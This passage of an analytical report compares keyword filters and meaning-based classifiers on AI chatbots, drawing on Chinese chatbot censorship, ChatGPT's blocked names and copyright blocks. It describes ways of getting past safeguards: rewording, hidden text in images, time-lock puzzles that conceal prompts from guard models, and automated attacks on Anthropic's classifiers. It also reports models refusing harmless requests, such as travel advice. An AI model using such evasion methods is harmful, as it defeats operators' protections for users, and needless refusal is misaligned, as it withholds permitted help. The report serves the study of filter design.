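| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |

These totals count every query that a service blocked at least once in five tries, so they overstate how often a user would have been blocked. Baidu-Chat blocked 78 percent of the queries at least once, but only 42 percent of individual tests (504 of 1,200). The figures were 49 and 32 percent for Kimi, and 37 and 19 percent for DeepSeek.

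All five companies are subject to the same Chinese rules on generative AI, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many queries as Doubao. The blocklists of Chinese chat apps differed similarly. Doubao may not have answered freely even when it didn't block a query, because a model can avoid a subject or repeat the official position without triggering a filter.

The researchers ran the main tests from the United States, so these filters also affected users outside China. Smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 found similar blocking. Five chatbots are a small part of the Chinese market. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 generative AI services had registered with the Chinese internet regulator by November 2025.

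### Predictable input blocks, unpredictable output blocks

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input stage, it did so in all five tests. Baidu-Chat blocked only one test at that stage, but it sometimes stopped a little later, before sending any search results.

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both forms of Chinese. Weibo was already blocking searches for "35" in 2012 because "May 35th" is code for June 4. DeepSeek also filtered "The Song of Grass Mud Horse", a reference to a joke from 2009. The companies may have reused old blocklists or compiled new ones that include old terms, but the network data can't show which.

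To find out what triggered the input filters, the researchers took the names and other sensitive phrases from each blocked query and sent them separately and in combination. Every blocked query contained at least one term or combination that triggered the filter without the rest of the query. This result fits a keyword filter with combination rules, but it can't rule out a semantic classifier, which might also flag a bare phrase about Tiananmen Square in 1989.

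The differences between languages are better evidence that the filters use word lists. Kimi's input filter blocked "Who is the leader of China?" in Simplified Chinese characters but not in Traditional ones. Qwen's filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, although Qwen usually answered them in Chinese. Separate word lists for each language or script could easily produce such differences. A classifier would be less likely to treat translations of the same question differently, though it might still be less accurate in some languages than in others.

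Ablove and colleagues also found that small changes of wording got past all the input and output filters, for every blocked query.

Output blocks were much less consistent. Only 29 of 349 output-blocked queries, or 8 percent, triggered an output block in all five tests. (The 349 exceeds 240 because a query counts once for each service that blocked its answer.) An input filter checks the same text in every test, but an output filter checks a new reply, and a language model rarely words two replies identically. An output filter could therefore produce this result even if it were consistent.

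Suppose half of a model's replies to a question contain a listed term, and the output filter blocks every reply that does. If a user asks five times, the filter has about a 97 percent chance of blocking at least one reply, but only about a 3 percent chance (0.5⁵) of blocking all five. Even if 90 percent of replies contain the term, the chance of blocking all five is only 59 percent. A user whose question has an even chance of being blocked can therefore often get an answer by asking again.

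Output blocks were most consistent on questions that are hard to answer without a sensitive term. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of the five tests in each language, because a correct answer names Xi Jinping. Baidu-Chat blocked its answers about as consistently when asked about tensions between the United States and China. Those answers usually mentioned territorial disputes in the South China Sea.

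Neither question asks for criticism of the government. In one test, Qwen's model replied that Xi was the president and had significant influence through his position in the Communist Party, but the user saw only a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content". WeChat also blocked neutral references to party policy before the party's 2017 congress.

Web searches may also affect what the filter finds. Of the queries that passed its input filter, DeepSeek answered 22 percent when it searched the web and 88 percent when it didn't. Search results could have added sensitive names to its replies. But DeepSeek controlled when it searched, and it may have searched mainly for more sensitive questions. Baidu-Chat showed the opposite pattern. It answered in 65 percent of tests when it completed a search and in 2 percent when it abandoned one.

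### Blocked answers that had already arrived

Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces while the model is still writing, so users don't have to wait for the whole text. If a filter finds a problem near the end, most of the reply has already reached the user's computer.

On DeepSeek and Qwen, the average blocked reply was almost as long as a complete one. Kimi tended to cut replies off earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the whole reply but displayed only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two.

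Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen about mass surveillance in China. According to their slides, their browser first received links to pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and *MIT Technology Review*, then several sentences about the monitoring of citizens, including arbitrary detention in Xinjiang. An error code then ended the reply, and the page replaced the text with a security warning.

The links themselves leak information. Kimi sent an average of 27 links per query, and Baidu-Chat sent almost 24. The Great Firewall blocks seven of the 33 web domains that appeared most often in the five services' results, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

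Few users would see this material, because reading it requires inspecting the network traffic, although some replies appeared briefly on the screen. A political censor may tolerate a leak that only technical users notice. The same kind of leak would be much more serious if the reply contained instructions for a weapon.

An operator can prevent the leak by holding back each reply until the filter has checked the whole reply, but if the model takes 20 seconds to write it, the user waits 20 seconds for the first word. Checking and releasing one paragraph at a time would shorten the wait, but if the terms of a combination rule were in different paragraphs, the filter could release the first paragraph before it detected the match.

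The researchers warn that the leaks may not last. Companies update these services often, and all five changed after January 2025. During the project, Alibaba opened Qwen, previously available only through a business site, to the public. Baidu-Chat began to offer DeepSeek's models, and Kimi started to accept Google accounts. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements and published the results, so the figures cover only one week in March 2025.

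### Refusals by the models themselves

A Chinese chatbot may also fail to answer because the model itself generates a refusal, rather than because a filter blocks the reply. Ablove and colleagues counted 57 such refusals, less than 1 percent of all tests. DeepSeek produced 36 of them, including refusals to describe the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialisation that led to a famine. These refusals were also inconsistent, since a question that led to one did so in only three of five tests on average.

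Training can also change a model's answers without making it refuse. When the researchers asked Qwen in Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, one of its five replies attributed the change to a normal rotation of officials. The other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) found far more refusals. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions covered events that Chinese social media had censored, topics in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

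| Model | Origin | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Three GPT and two Llama models | United States | 0 to 3% |

Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained an expression such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This keyword rule agreed with other assessments more than 90 percent of the time. It works well here because models apologise in a few standard phrases, which are not disguised to evade detection.

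DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the time in Pan and Xu's study but only 3 percent in the other, which tested its website. Different questions and model versions may explain part of the gap. Pan and Xu also used an API, a connection that lets other programs send text to a model, and they couldn't see whether an apology came from the model or from a filter on the company's server. If some of the refusals they counted were filter blocks, it is fairer to compare their figure with the website's refusals and blocks combined. The website had 36 refusals and 230 blocks, a total of 266 in 1,200 tests, or 22 percent.

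Government rules might have caused the refusals, or the models might have known less about these subjects because they were trained on censored Chinese text. Pan and Xu therefore asked the questions in English as well. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics, so general technical weakness can't explain most of the gap on sensitive ones.

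The timing is also consistent with China's rules for generative AI causing the refusals. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less than the three later Chinese models. However, ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference, and Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that the rules caused the refusals.

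Chinese models also gave false answers. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models that the researchers assessed for accuracy. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 percent, within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A user who has never heard of Liu may believe that answer, but would know that something was missing if they got an apology instead.

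Some of the slant comes from the training data and would remain if a filter were removed. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models answered more positively about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English.

The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, summarises research in which major American models often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi but readily criticised democratic ones. American models had low refusal rates in Pan and Xu's study, but most of its questions asked for information, which is a different task.

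Chatbots can refuse harmless questions, just as keyword filters can block them. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Great Wall at Mutianyu, it declined. They suggest that inscriptions praising Mao near the site may have been the reason, but they couldn't confirm this.

### The names ChatGPT wouldn't print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't print the name "David Mayer". This is the best-documented word block on an American chatbot. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the chatbot would start to answer a question about him, then delete its text and display "I'm unable to produce a response." Users soon found five more blocked names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

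Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the output. The names caused no problem through OpenAI's API or its test site for developers, so the block was probably in the ChatGPT service and not in the model's training. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that a chat ended if "David Mayer" appeared anywhere in the user's message. OpenAI may have filtered the input too, or the model may have repeated the name in its reply.

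Hood's name was probably the first on the list. He is an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated false statements that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. In April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the statements. By mid-2023, Ars Technica's reporters had found that ChatGPT couldn't process his name.

The other names are harder to explain. Turley, a law professor, had written publicly about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented about him. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complains that people who looked him up had been getting an error message for more than a year. Scorza, an Italian lawyer, tests data protection rules by using himself as an example. Zittrain, another law professor, said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him. Mark Walters, a radio host who did sue OpenAI for defamation, wasn't on the list.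 Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* interprets the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats.

OpenAI gave only a partial explanation. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) quotes a spokesman who said ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. The company also said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It had lifted that block by 3 December, a week after the first known complaint on Reddit, but the other five names still caused errors.

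In Hood's case, OpenAI only needed to stop one false story. Suppose ChatGPT would have written 1,000 replies naming him, 50 of them repeating that story. Blocking his name would stop all 50 but also 950 harmless replies, a precision of 5 percent. Some of those 950 would have correctly described him as a whistleblower.

A name block also affects everyone who shares the name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Other people can also trigger the block on purpose. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the data company Scale AI, showed that the name in faint lettering inside a picture could stop a chat, and the user might never notice why. A website owner could have used one of the names to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

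### Famous characters in image and video generators

Recent disputes over blocked names in image and video generators have mostly been about copyright. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, copyright owners had to opt out if they didn't want users to make videos of their characters. After owners complained, OpenAI required their permission before users could include the characters.

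The effects appeared within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists* reports that Sora had apparently begun to block prompts that mentioned "South Park". 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that Sora also refused to show Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh, or Dracula in Paris, citing "similarity to third-party content".

Those refusals look like overblocking, because the US copyright on the original versions of all three characters has expired. But Steamboat Willie is an early Mickey Mouse, and Disney still owns the later versions of Mickey and its own design for Winnie the Pooh. A filter that checks only the name can't determine which version the user wants or which one the model will draw.

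404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* describes how users also got past the new restrictions by changing their wording. According to the article, refusing prompts by keyword is the simplest and cheapest way to moderate such a generator, while detecting forbidden content in finished images is more expensive but effective. The article notes that OpenAI hadn't disclosed exactly how Sora's moderation worked.

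Sora evidently used more than a word list. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes checks on prompts and outputs, including multiple video frames and transcripts of the sound. In *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports trying to make a video three times with a nearly identical image. The first two attempts worked, and the third was blocked. A check on the finished video could explain this, because the model produces a different video each time, just as chatbots produce different replies. But this is one person's report, and the image wasn't exactly the same.

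Google took longer to respond to a similar complaint. Disney sent it a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025, shortly before announcing a three-year deal to license more than 250 characters to OpenAI. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* found that Google's Gemini chatbot still produced Disney characters on 13 and 23 December. By February 2026, Gemini blocked requests for them and displayed a message asking users to edit their prompts, but it still drew Shrek, whom Disney does not own.

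In Android Authority's tests, Gemini refused both explicit and subtle requests for Disney characters, which suggests that Google checked for more than the characters' names. But Haughton reports in *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise* that his site could still generate some Disney images.

These blocks followed complaints and contracts, much as Chinese companies' lists follow news events and official instructions. Like those lists, they can go out of date. For example, a character's name might need to come off the list when the character's owner signs a licence, and go back on when the licence ends.

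### From political filters to safety filters

Some of the findings from China should also apply to filters against dangerous content, because they don't depend on which topic is filtered. An output filter will give inconsistent results on any topic where the model sometimes writes a word on the filter's list and sometimes doesn't. Any service that sends a reply before checking all of it can leak the part it was supposed to block.

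The blocking rates are a poor guide to safety filters. Experts chose 80 questions they expected to be sensitive, and the researchers didn't test a sample of ordinary messages, so nobody can calculate from these tests how many false alarms a typical user would get. Even among Chinese chatbots answering the same political questions under the same law, blocking totals ranged from 14 to 186.

The filters also have different aims. A political censor may want to stop all discussion of the 1989 killings, so blocking the date achieves most of that aim, whatever the user meant. Disney similarly objected to unlicensed pictures of its characters in general. A safety filter usually has to let through most uses of the words it looks for, because few of the chemists, nurses and novelists who write about poisons intend to poison anyone.

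This makes safety a harder task for a word list. Even with the carefully built biology list in *Deep Ignorance*, about half of the flagged documents weren't the kind it was meant to catch. Companies may also tolerate different errors. A Chinese company risks its licence if its chatbot writes something forbidden, so it has a reason to accept a chatbot that can't name the country's president. A company that sells an assistant to hospitals would lose customers if it couldn't discuss overdoses.

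The result of evading a filter also depends on the model behind it. The Chinese output filters often blocked text that the model had written, such as a plain statement of who leads China, and the model usually answered questions that got past the filters. Developers of safety systems normally also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a request that gets past the word list may still fail. Researchers got around the Chinese filters easily, which is good evidence about the filters but probably overstates how often the same approach would produce a dangerous answer from a model with effective safety training.

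## Does the comparison hold when the reader is a language model?

The history of keyword filters on social media supports a general argument about why they fail against determined users. It has four premises:

1. The filter matches forms of words, not meanings.
2. Users can find forms that aren't on the blocklist.
3. The intended readers still understand those forms.
4. Blocking the new forms would cause too many false alarms.

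If all four premises are true, a blocklist will eventually fail to stop people who are willing to make an effort. The evidence for them from China is fairly good, but it comes from people writing for other people. A chatbot user writes in private for a language model, and the company that runs the filter usually runs the model too. These differences change each premise, sometimes in the user's favour and sometimes in the company's.

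### A rule about words

A keyword filter matches the forms of words by definition, so that premise holds for language models as well. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that a computer can enforce a list of banned phrases without errors, in time proportional to the length of the text. But if the list bans "bomb" and someone writes "explosive device", the filter follows its rule correctly by letting the phrase through, even though the operator wanted to block the meaning.

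An AI company already runs a language model, so unlike Chinese forums in 2013, it can have that model, or a smaller one, judge requests and replies by their meaning. A request that gets past the blocklist may therefore still be stopped. But the extra check costs money and delays the reply, so the company has a reason to use a checker weaker than the model it protects.

### Cheap attempts and suspended accounts

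Finding an unlisted form is at least as easy on a chatbot as on social media. In the tests of five Chinese chatbots, small changes in wording got past the filters for every blocked query. A failed attempt takes a few seconds, and unlike a Weibo user, a chatbot user doesn't risk losing followers.

The user can also influence which words the output filter has to check. On social media, people had to alter their own posts. A chatbot writes the reply, but it follows the user's instructions about style, language and format.

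On the other hand, the provider can see every attempt and can suspend the account. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of getting through, and each failed attempt has a probability *q* of leading to a suspension. The chance that the user succeeds before losing the account is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

The table shows the results if 5 percent of attempts get through.

| Chance of suspension after each failure | Chance of success with one account | Chance of success with ten accounts |
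|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 99% |
| 50% | 10% | 63% |
| 100% | 5% | 40% |

Suspension can therefore be a strong defence, but only if new accounts are hard to get. Requiring proof of identity makes them much harder to get than requiring an email address.

A keyword filter is also a poor basis for suspending people. In the earlier example of a million messages, about 99 percent of its flags were false alarms, so a provider that suspended people for every flag would mostly punish harmless users. The provider can see every attempt, but to make use of that it needs a way to distinguish a persistent attacker from a novelist whose writing keeps triggering the filter, and a word list can't do this. An attempt that gets through without anyone recognising it as harmful doesn't count against the user.

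### A reader that understands, but may not cooperate

People on social media can disguise a message only so far before readers stop understanding it, as the Weibo homophone experiment showed. A capable language model is much better than people at reading altered text.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse models perform when users disguise their requests or surround them with other instructions. The researchers, from Anthropic, applied 28 methods of getting past safeguards to five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tested, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 percent when it was set to think for as long as possible.

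The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, so the figures apply to a persistent user. Losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8 percent on the set that required the most and 12 percent on the set that required the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 percent. Disguising a request may therefore still reduce a model's performance on long or difficult work.

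This has changed quickly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, Claude Opus 4, on the most demanding of the same question sets. It normally answered 74.2 percent correctly, but only 49 percent under one method of disguise and 32.3 percent under another. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. The two studies used different methods, but Zhu and colleagues found the same trend among models they tested side by side. They recommend that developers not count on disguise to make a model less useful to an attacker.

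People who wrote "May 35th" on Weibo were writing for readers who wanted to get the message, but a model may understand a disguised request and still refuse it. The multiple-choice tests measure how well models answer disguised exam questions, so they don't show how often models would comply with a dangerous request.

The provider can also use a second copy of the model as the filter, and that copy can probably see through any disguise the first can. In the experiment with false claims about COVID-19, where the same model acted as reader and detector, almost no method both escaped detection and stayed readable. The model's ability to read disguised text helps a user evade the filter only to the extent that the filter reads less well or has less time.

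### Variants that appear only once

On social media, a coded word has to spread before it is useful, which gives censors a chance to notice it. Suppose 10,000 people each use the same substitute once, and a censor adds it to the blocklist after seeing it 100 times. The new entry can still stop 9,900 posts. But if 10,000 chatbot users each invent a different substitute and use it once, blocking a substitute after it appears stops nothing, because nobody will write it again.

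The premise about false alarms hardly matters for these private variants. By the time the operator learns of a new form, there is nothing left to block, so it never has to decide whether blocking the form is worth the false alarms. The premise still applies to methods that people publish and others copy. These appear repeatedly in the provider's records, so the provider can list them and accept the resulting false alarms, or train a classifier on them.

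Privacy also makes it harder for casual users to learn from determined ones. Weibo users picked up substitutes for the taxi driver's name from other people's posts, but chatbot users can't see each other's conversations, so someone whose question gets blocked has to look elsewhere for a way around the filter. A word list may therefore keep working against casual users for longer on a chatbot than on a social network.

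A chatbot's answer goes only to the user who got past the filter, so other users have to get past it themselves unless the first one publishes the answer. That helps the provider, but the answer also reaches its only intended reader immediately. Weibo could delete a post after half an hour and still keep most of its potential readers from seeing it. A chatbot provider that finds an answer the next day can suspend the account but can't take back the information.

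If the provider filters by meaning, it may also be able to block new forms without many false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues report that their latest classifier system would have refused 0.05 percent of the queries sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. False alarms would make up at most that share of all queries, since some of the refused requests were presumably harmful. So the argument from history, which works well against a word list, doesn't necessarily work against a filter based on meaning. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that such filters also have limits.

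### Glukhov and colleagues on judging outputs by meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that some limits on filtering by meaning would remain however good the filter became. One of their results concerns computer programs, which many language models can write. An operator might want to block any program that would do damage, but according to Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way, if some programs do and others don't.

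For example, a program might run a long search and delete the user's files if the search succeeds. To classify the program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether the search will ever succeed. For some searches, there is no general way to find out except to run them, possibly forever. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have neither. They note that detecting malicious software is still difficult in practice.

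Their other main result does cover replies of limited length. It concerns an output filter that has access only to the reply, and not to a reversible code shared by the user and the model. Any harmless-looking reply could then stand for a harmful one, just as "May 35th" stands for June 4. If the operator considers a coded text as unacceptable as the plain version, the filter has to block every text that might be code for something forbidden. Any text might be, so the filter can only block everything or nothing.

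This proof assumes that the model can apply the code accurately, which many models in 2023 could not do reliably. It also assumes that the filter doesn't have the code. But the user normally has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that processes the request together with the reply receives that explanation too. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such a filter.

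They also warn that someone could ask for several harmless pieces of information separately and combine them into something harmful. No filter that checks one exchange at a time can rule this out, whether it checks words or meanings. But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, and someone who knows that much may not need the model's help.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat filtering as a security problem. They suggest measures such as monitoring users and controlling which users and sources of information can reach which tools. A company could also restrict a model to pre-approved replies, but the model would then be little more than a large table of answers.

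*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the argument, points out that monitoring has limits too, because a person can spread requests over several accounts or over models from different providers. It also concedes that the argument considers the worst case. Undecidable programs exist, but attackers may not be able to find and use them reliably, so requiring a filter's decisions to always be provably correct may be too strict.

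### Ball and colleagues on filters weaker than the model

A filter also has to work quickly. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a filter has much less computing time than the model it protects. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a set amount of calculation.

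In the best-known version, the creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The solver starts with a given number, squares it, divides by *n*, keeps the remainder, and repeats this *t* times. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't help. The creator knows *p* and *q*, so they can raise the starting number to the remainder of 2ᵗ after division by (*p* − 1) × (*q* − 1), instead of to the power 2ᵗ.

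For example, suppose *p* is 7, *q* is 11, the starting number is 2 and *t* is 10. The solver has to square ten times to get 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴, which is also 16. In a real puzzle the primes have hundreds of digits and *t* can be in the billions, so the solver needs hours while the creator needs only moments. Cryptographers believe solvers have no shortcut, but nobody has proved it.

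Ball and colleagues hide a harmful instruction in an ordinary-looking prompt, behind a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model and some way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The "some model" in this result is one the researchers constructed to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey what it finds, and they admit that this behaviour may be contrived. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply that an outside filter should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good answer for a regulator that wants to filter models it isn't allowed to inspect. It is less convincing for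 a company that filters its own model, because the company needs a filter for that model only and can test how the model behaves.

However, the gap between filter and model does exist in real products. Ball and colleagues note that most guard models are far smaller than the models they protect, because large ones would be slow and expensive. In a later experiment inspired by the proof, researchers got harmful answers from several existing commercial chatbots.

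Ball and colleagues also ran a small test of two guard models on 1,097 prompts designed to get past safeguards. Even without disguise, Llama Guard let through 34 percent of them and ShieldGemma 79 percent. The guards misclassified text they had enough time to process, so time-lock puzzles don't explain these misses. Disguising the prompts made Llama Guard miss many more.

Another of their theorems covers output filters, including filters that run for longer than the model. The harm in this theorem depends on something that neither the model nor the filter can work out in the time it has. One of their examples is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients. The theorem doesn't show that a plain recipe for a bomb is hard to recognise, and the researchers note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine.

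### What the proofs leave open

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents Ball and colleagues' result as true of any filter-based system and any future technology. This claim is broader than the theorem about prompts, which applies only when the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) include the first condition, that the filter must be "substantially cheaper than the model it guards".

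In the conference version, Ball and colleagues draw the broad conclusion that companies must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. Their proof shows that, for some model, a filter using much less computation than the model can fail completely. It doesn't show how often such filters fail on the models people use, or that a filter using as much computation as the model would succeed.

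Amer and colleagues come closest to a reply. They discuss both groups' work and try to establish exactly what such proofs imply. They show that if a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect filter exists only when an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rule forbids it.

| What the rule forbids | Is a perfect filter possible? |
|---|---|
| Texts that contain a banned phrase | Yes |
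| All false statements of arithmetic, and no true ones | No |
| Programs that would perform a harmful action if someone ran them | No |
| A harmful action that a running program is about to perform | Yes, if a monitor sees every action and can stop it |
| Any precisely defined set of texts up to a fixed length | Yes in principle |

The last row covers real chatbots, because their replies have a maximum length. But "in principle" includes filters that nobody could build. For example, a table of every text of up to 1,000 characters in a 30-character alphabet would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries.

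The row about running programs is more useful in practice. An operator that doesn't want an AI agent to make payments can block the payment command without judging the conversation that led to it. This is also matching by form, but the command being matched is the harmful act itself, so no other wording would get around the block.

Amer and colleagues prove that where no perfect filter is possible, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, though those could all be texts that nobody will ever write. They also show that for any given pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of the permitted texts as one likes. But there may be no general method for finding that filter.

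A low average error isn't necessarily reassuring either. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from someone who wants to cause harm, and a tenth of those attempts succeed. Only one use in 100,000 causes harm, but on a service with a million uses a day, that is ten harmful uses daily. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule about meaning specify how many errors are acceptable, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker.

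The experimental evidence that filters reach a floor in practice is weak. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested filters that chose the least risky of several replies from a model, with some filters scoring risk by keywords. The more replies a filter could examine, the fewer harmful ones it let through, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and filter. However, the researchers also used keywords to decide which replies were harmful. A harmless reply containing a listed word would count as harmful, which could produce a floor even if every reply were safe.

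Anthropic's classifiers are a better test, and neither theory fully covers them. They check the reply together with the request, so Glukhov and colleagues' strict result about coded replies doesn't apply. They also use the protected model's internal signals, which Ball and colleagues' filters don't have access to. Part of the check takes very little extra compute because the model has already done most of the processing. Testers hired to break the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, but none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

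Zhu and colleagues later tested an automated attack on the classifiers Anthropic had deployed. Depending on the model, the attack got between 92 and 100 percent of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers, and the models lost less than 5 percent of their performance. Filters that classify text by meaning can therefore fail badly against an attacker with enough skill and computing power. But an automated search needs many attempts, which gives the provider a chance to notice them and suspend the account before the search succeeds.

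## What a word list can still do beside filters that read meaning

Getting past Anthropic's classifiers takes skill, but almost anyone can get past a word list. The list can still be useful to an operator that has both. How useful depends on whether the text it has to catch has a fixed form and whether users have a reason to disguise it.

### Fixed forms and reasons to evade

| | No reason to disguise the text | A reason to disguise it |
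|---|---|---|
| **Fixed form** | An employee pastes a customer's card number into a chatbot by mistake | An employee tries to smuggle out a secret key |
| **Many possible wordings** | A user describes suicidal thoughts | A user wants instructions for making a poison |

Card numbers suit a keyword filter because one regular expression can describe them all, and because someone who pastes one by mistake hasn't disguised it. They also have a built-in test. The filter doubles every other digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. In a valid number, the total is a multiple of 10. Only one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, so the test removes about 90 percent of the false alarms that order numbers and similar numbers would cause.

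A secret key, such as the password a program uses to log in to a database, is even more distinctive. There are about 5 × 10⁷¹ possible strings of 40 letters and digits, so nobody will type a listed one by accident. The key also has no synonyms, since a description of it won't log anyone in. But an employee who wants to smuggle it out can write it backwards. A blocklist of keys is also worth stealing, so the operator can store a fingerprint of each key instead of the key itself, as WeChat does with banned image files, and compare it with the fingerprint of every 40-character stretch of the text.

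A keyword filter on a model's output works well for a company's own banned phrases if the company objects to the wording itself. For example, a bank might forbid its chatbot to write "guaranteed returns". The chatbot may still write "you can't lose money", without any attempt at evasion. If the bank wants to prevent the promise in any wording, it also needs a semantic classifier. OpenAI's block on the name "Brian Hood" had the same problem, because it could match his name but not every wording of the false story about him.

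People who describe suicidal thoughts to a chatbot usually have no reason to avoid particular words, so a list of common phrases can keep working for years. It will miss people who use other phrases, and flag people who say they nearly died laughing. Someone who wants to make a poison has just as many wordings to choose from, and a reason to pick one that isn't on the list. A list can stop people who don't bother to reword their requests, but it can't be the main defence.

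### Two checks in a row

Some operators might use a word list, which takes little compute, to decide which messages a more compute-intensive classifier should check. In the earlier example of a million messages, 100 of them harmful, the list flags 80 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones. If a semantic classifier then checks only those, and keeps the flag on 95 percent of the harmful messages and 2 percent of the harmless ones, 76 harmful and about 200 harmless messages remain flagged. Precision rises from 0.8 percent to about 28 percent, and the classifier checks only about 1 percent of the traffic.

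But the classifier never receives the 20 harmful messages that the list missed. The whole system catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 of the harmful messages, and even a perfect classifier couldn't raise that share above 80 percent. If users learn to avoid the listed words and the list flags only 40 harmful messages, the system catches 38. The operator may not notice, because the classifier's records contain only messages the list flagged.

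Alternatively, the classifier could check every message. With the same error rates, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful messages but also flag 19,998 harmless ones, for a precision of about 0.5 percent. This design therefore needs a classifier with far fewer false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of harmless messages instead of 2 percent, it would raise about 500 false alarms and precision would be 16 percent.

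If the list's errors were independent of the classifier's, the list would flag four of the five harmful messages that the classifier missed. Blocking everything on the list would stop those four but add almost 10,000 false alarms. It makes more sense to send the list's flags to a second, more careful classifier. If that classifier flagged 95 percent of the harmful messages and 2 percent of the harmless ones, the operator would catch nearly four more harmful messages, with about 200 more false alarms. The real gain would probably be smaller, because someone who disguises a request well enough to fool a classifier has probably avoided the listed words too.

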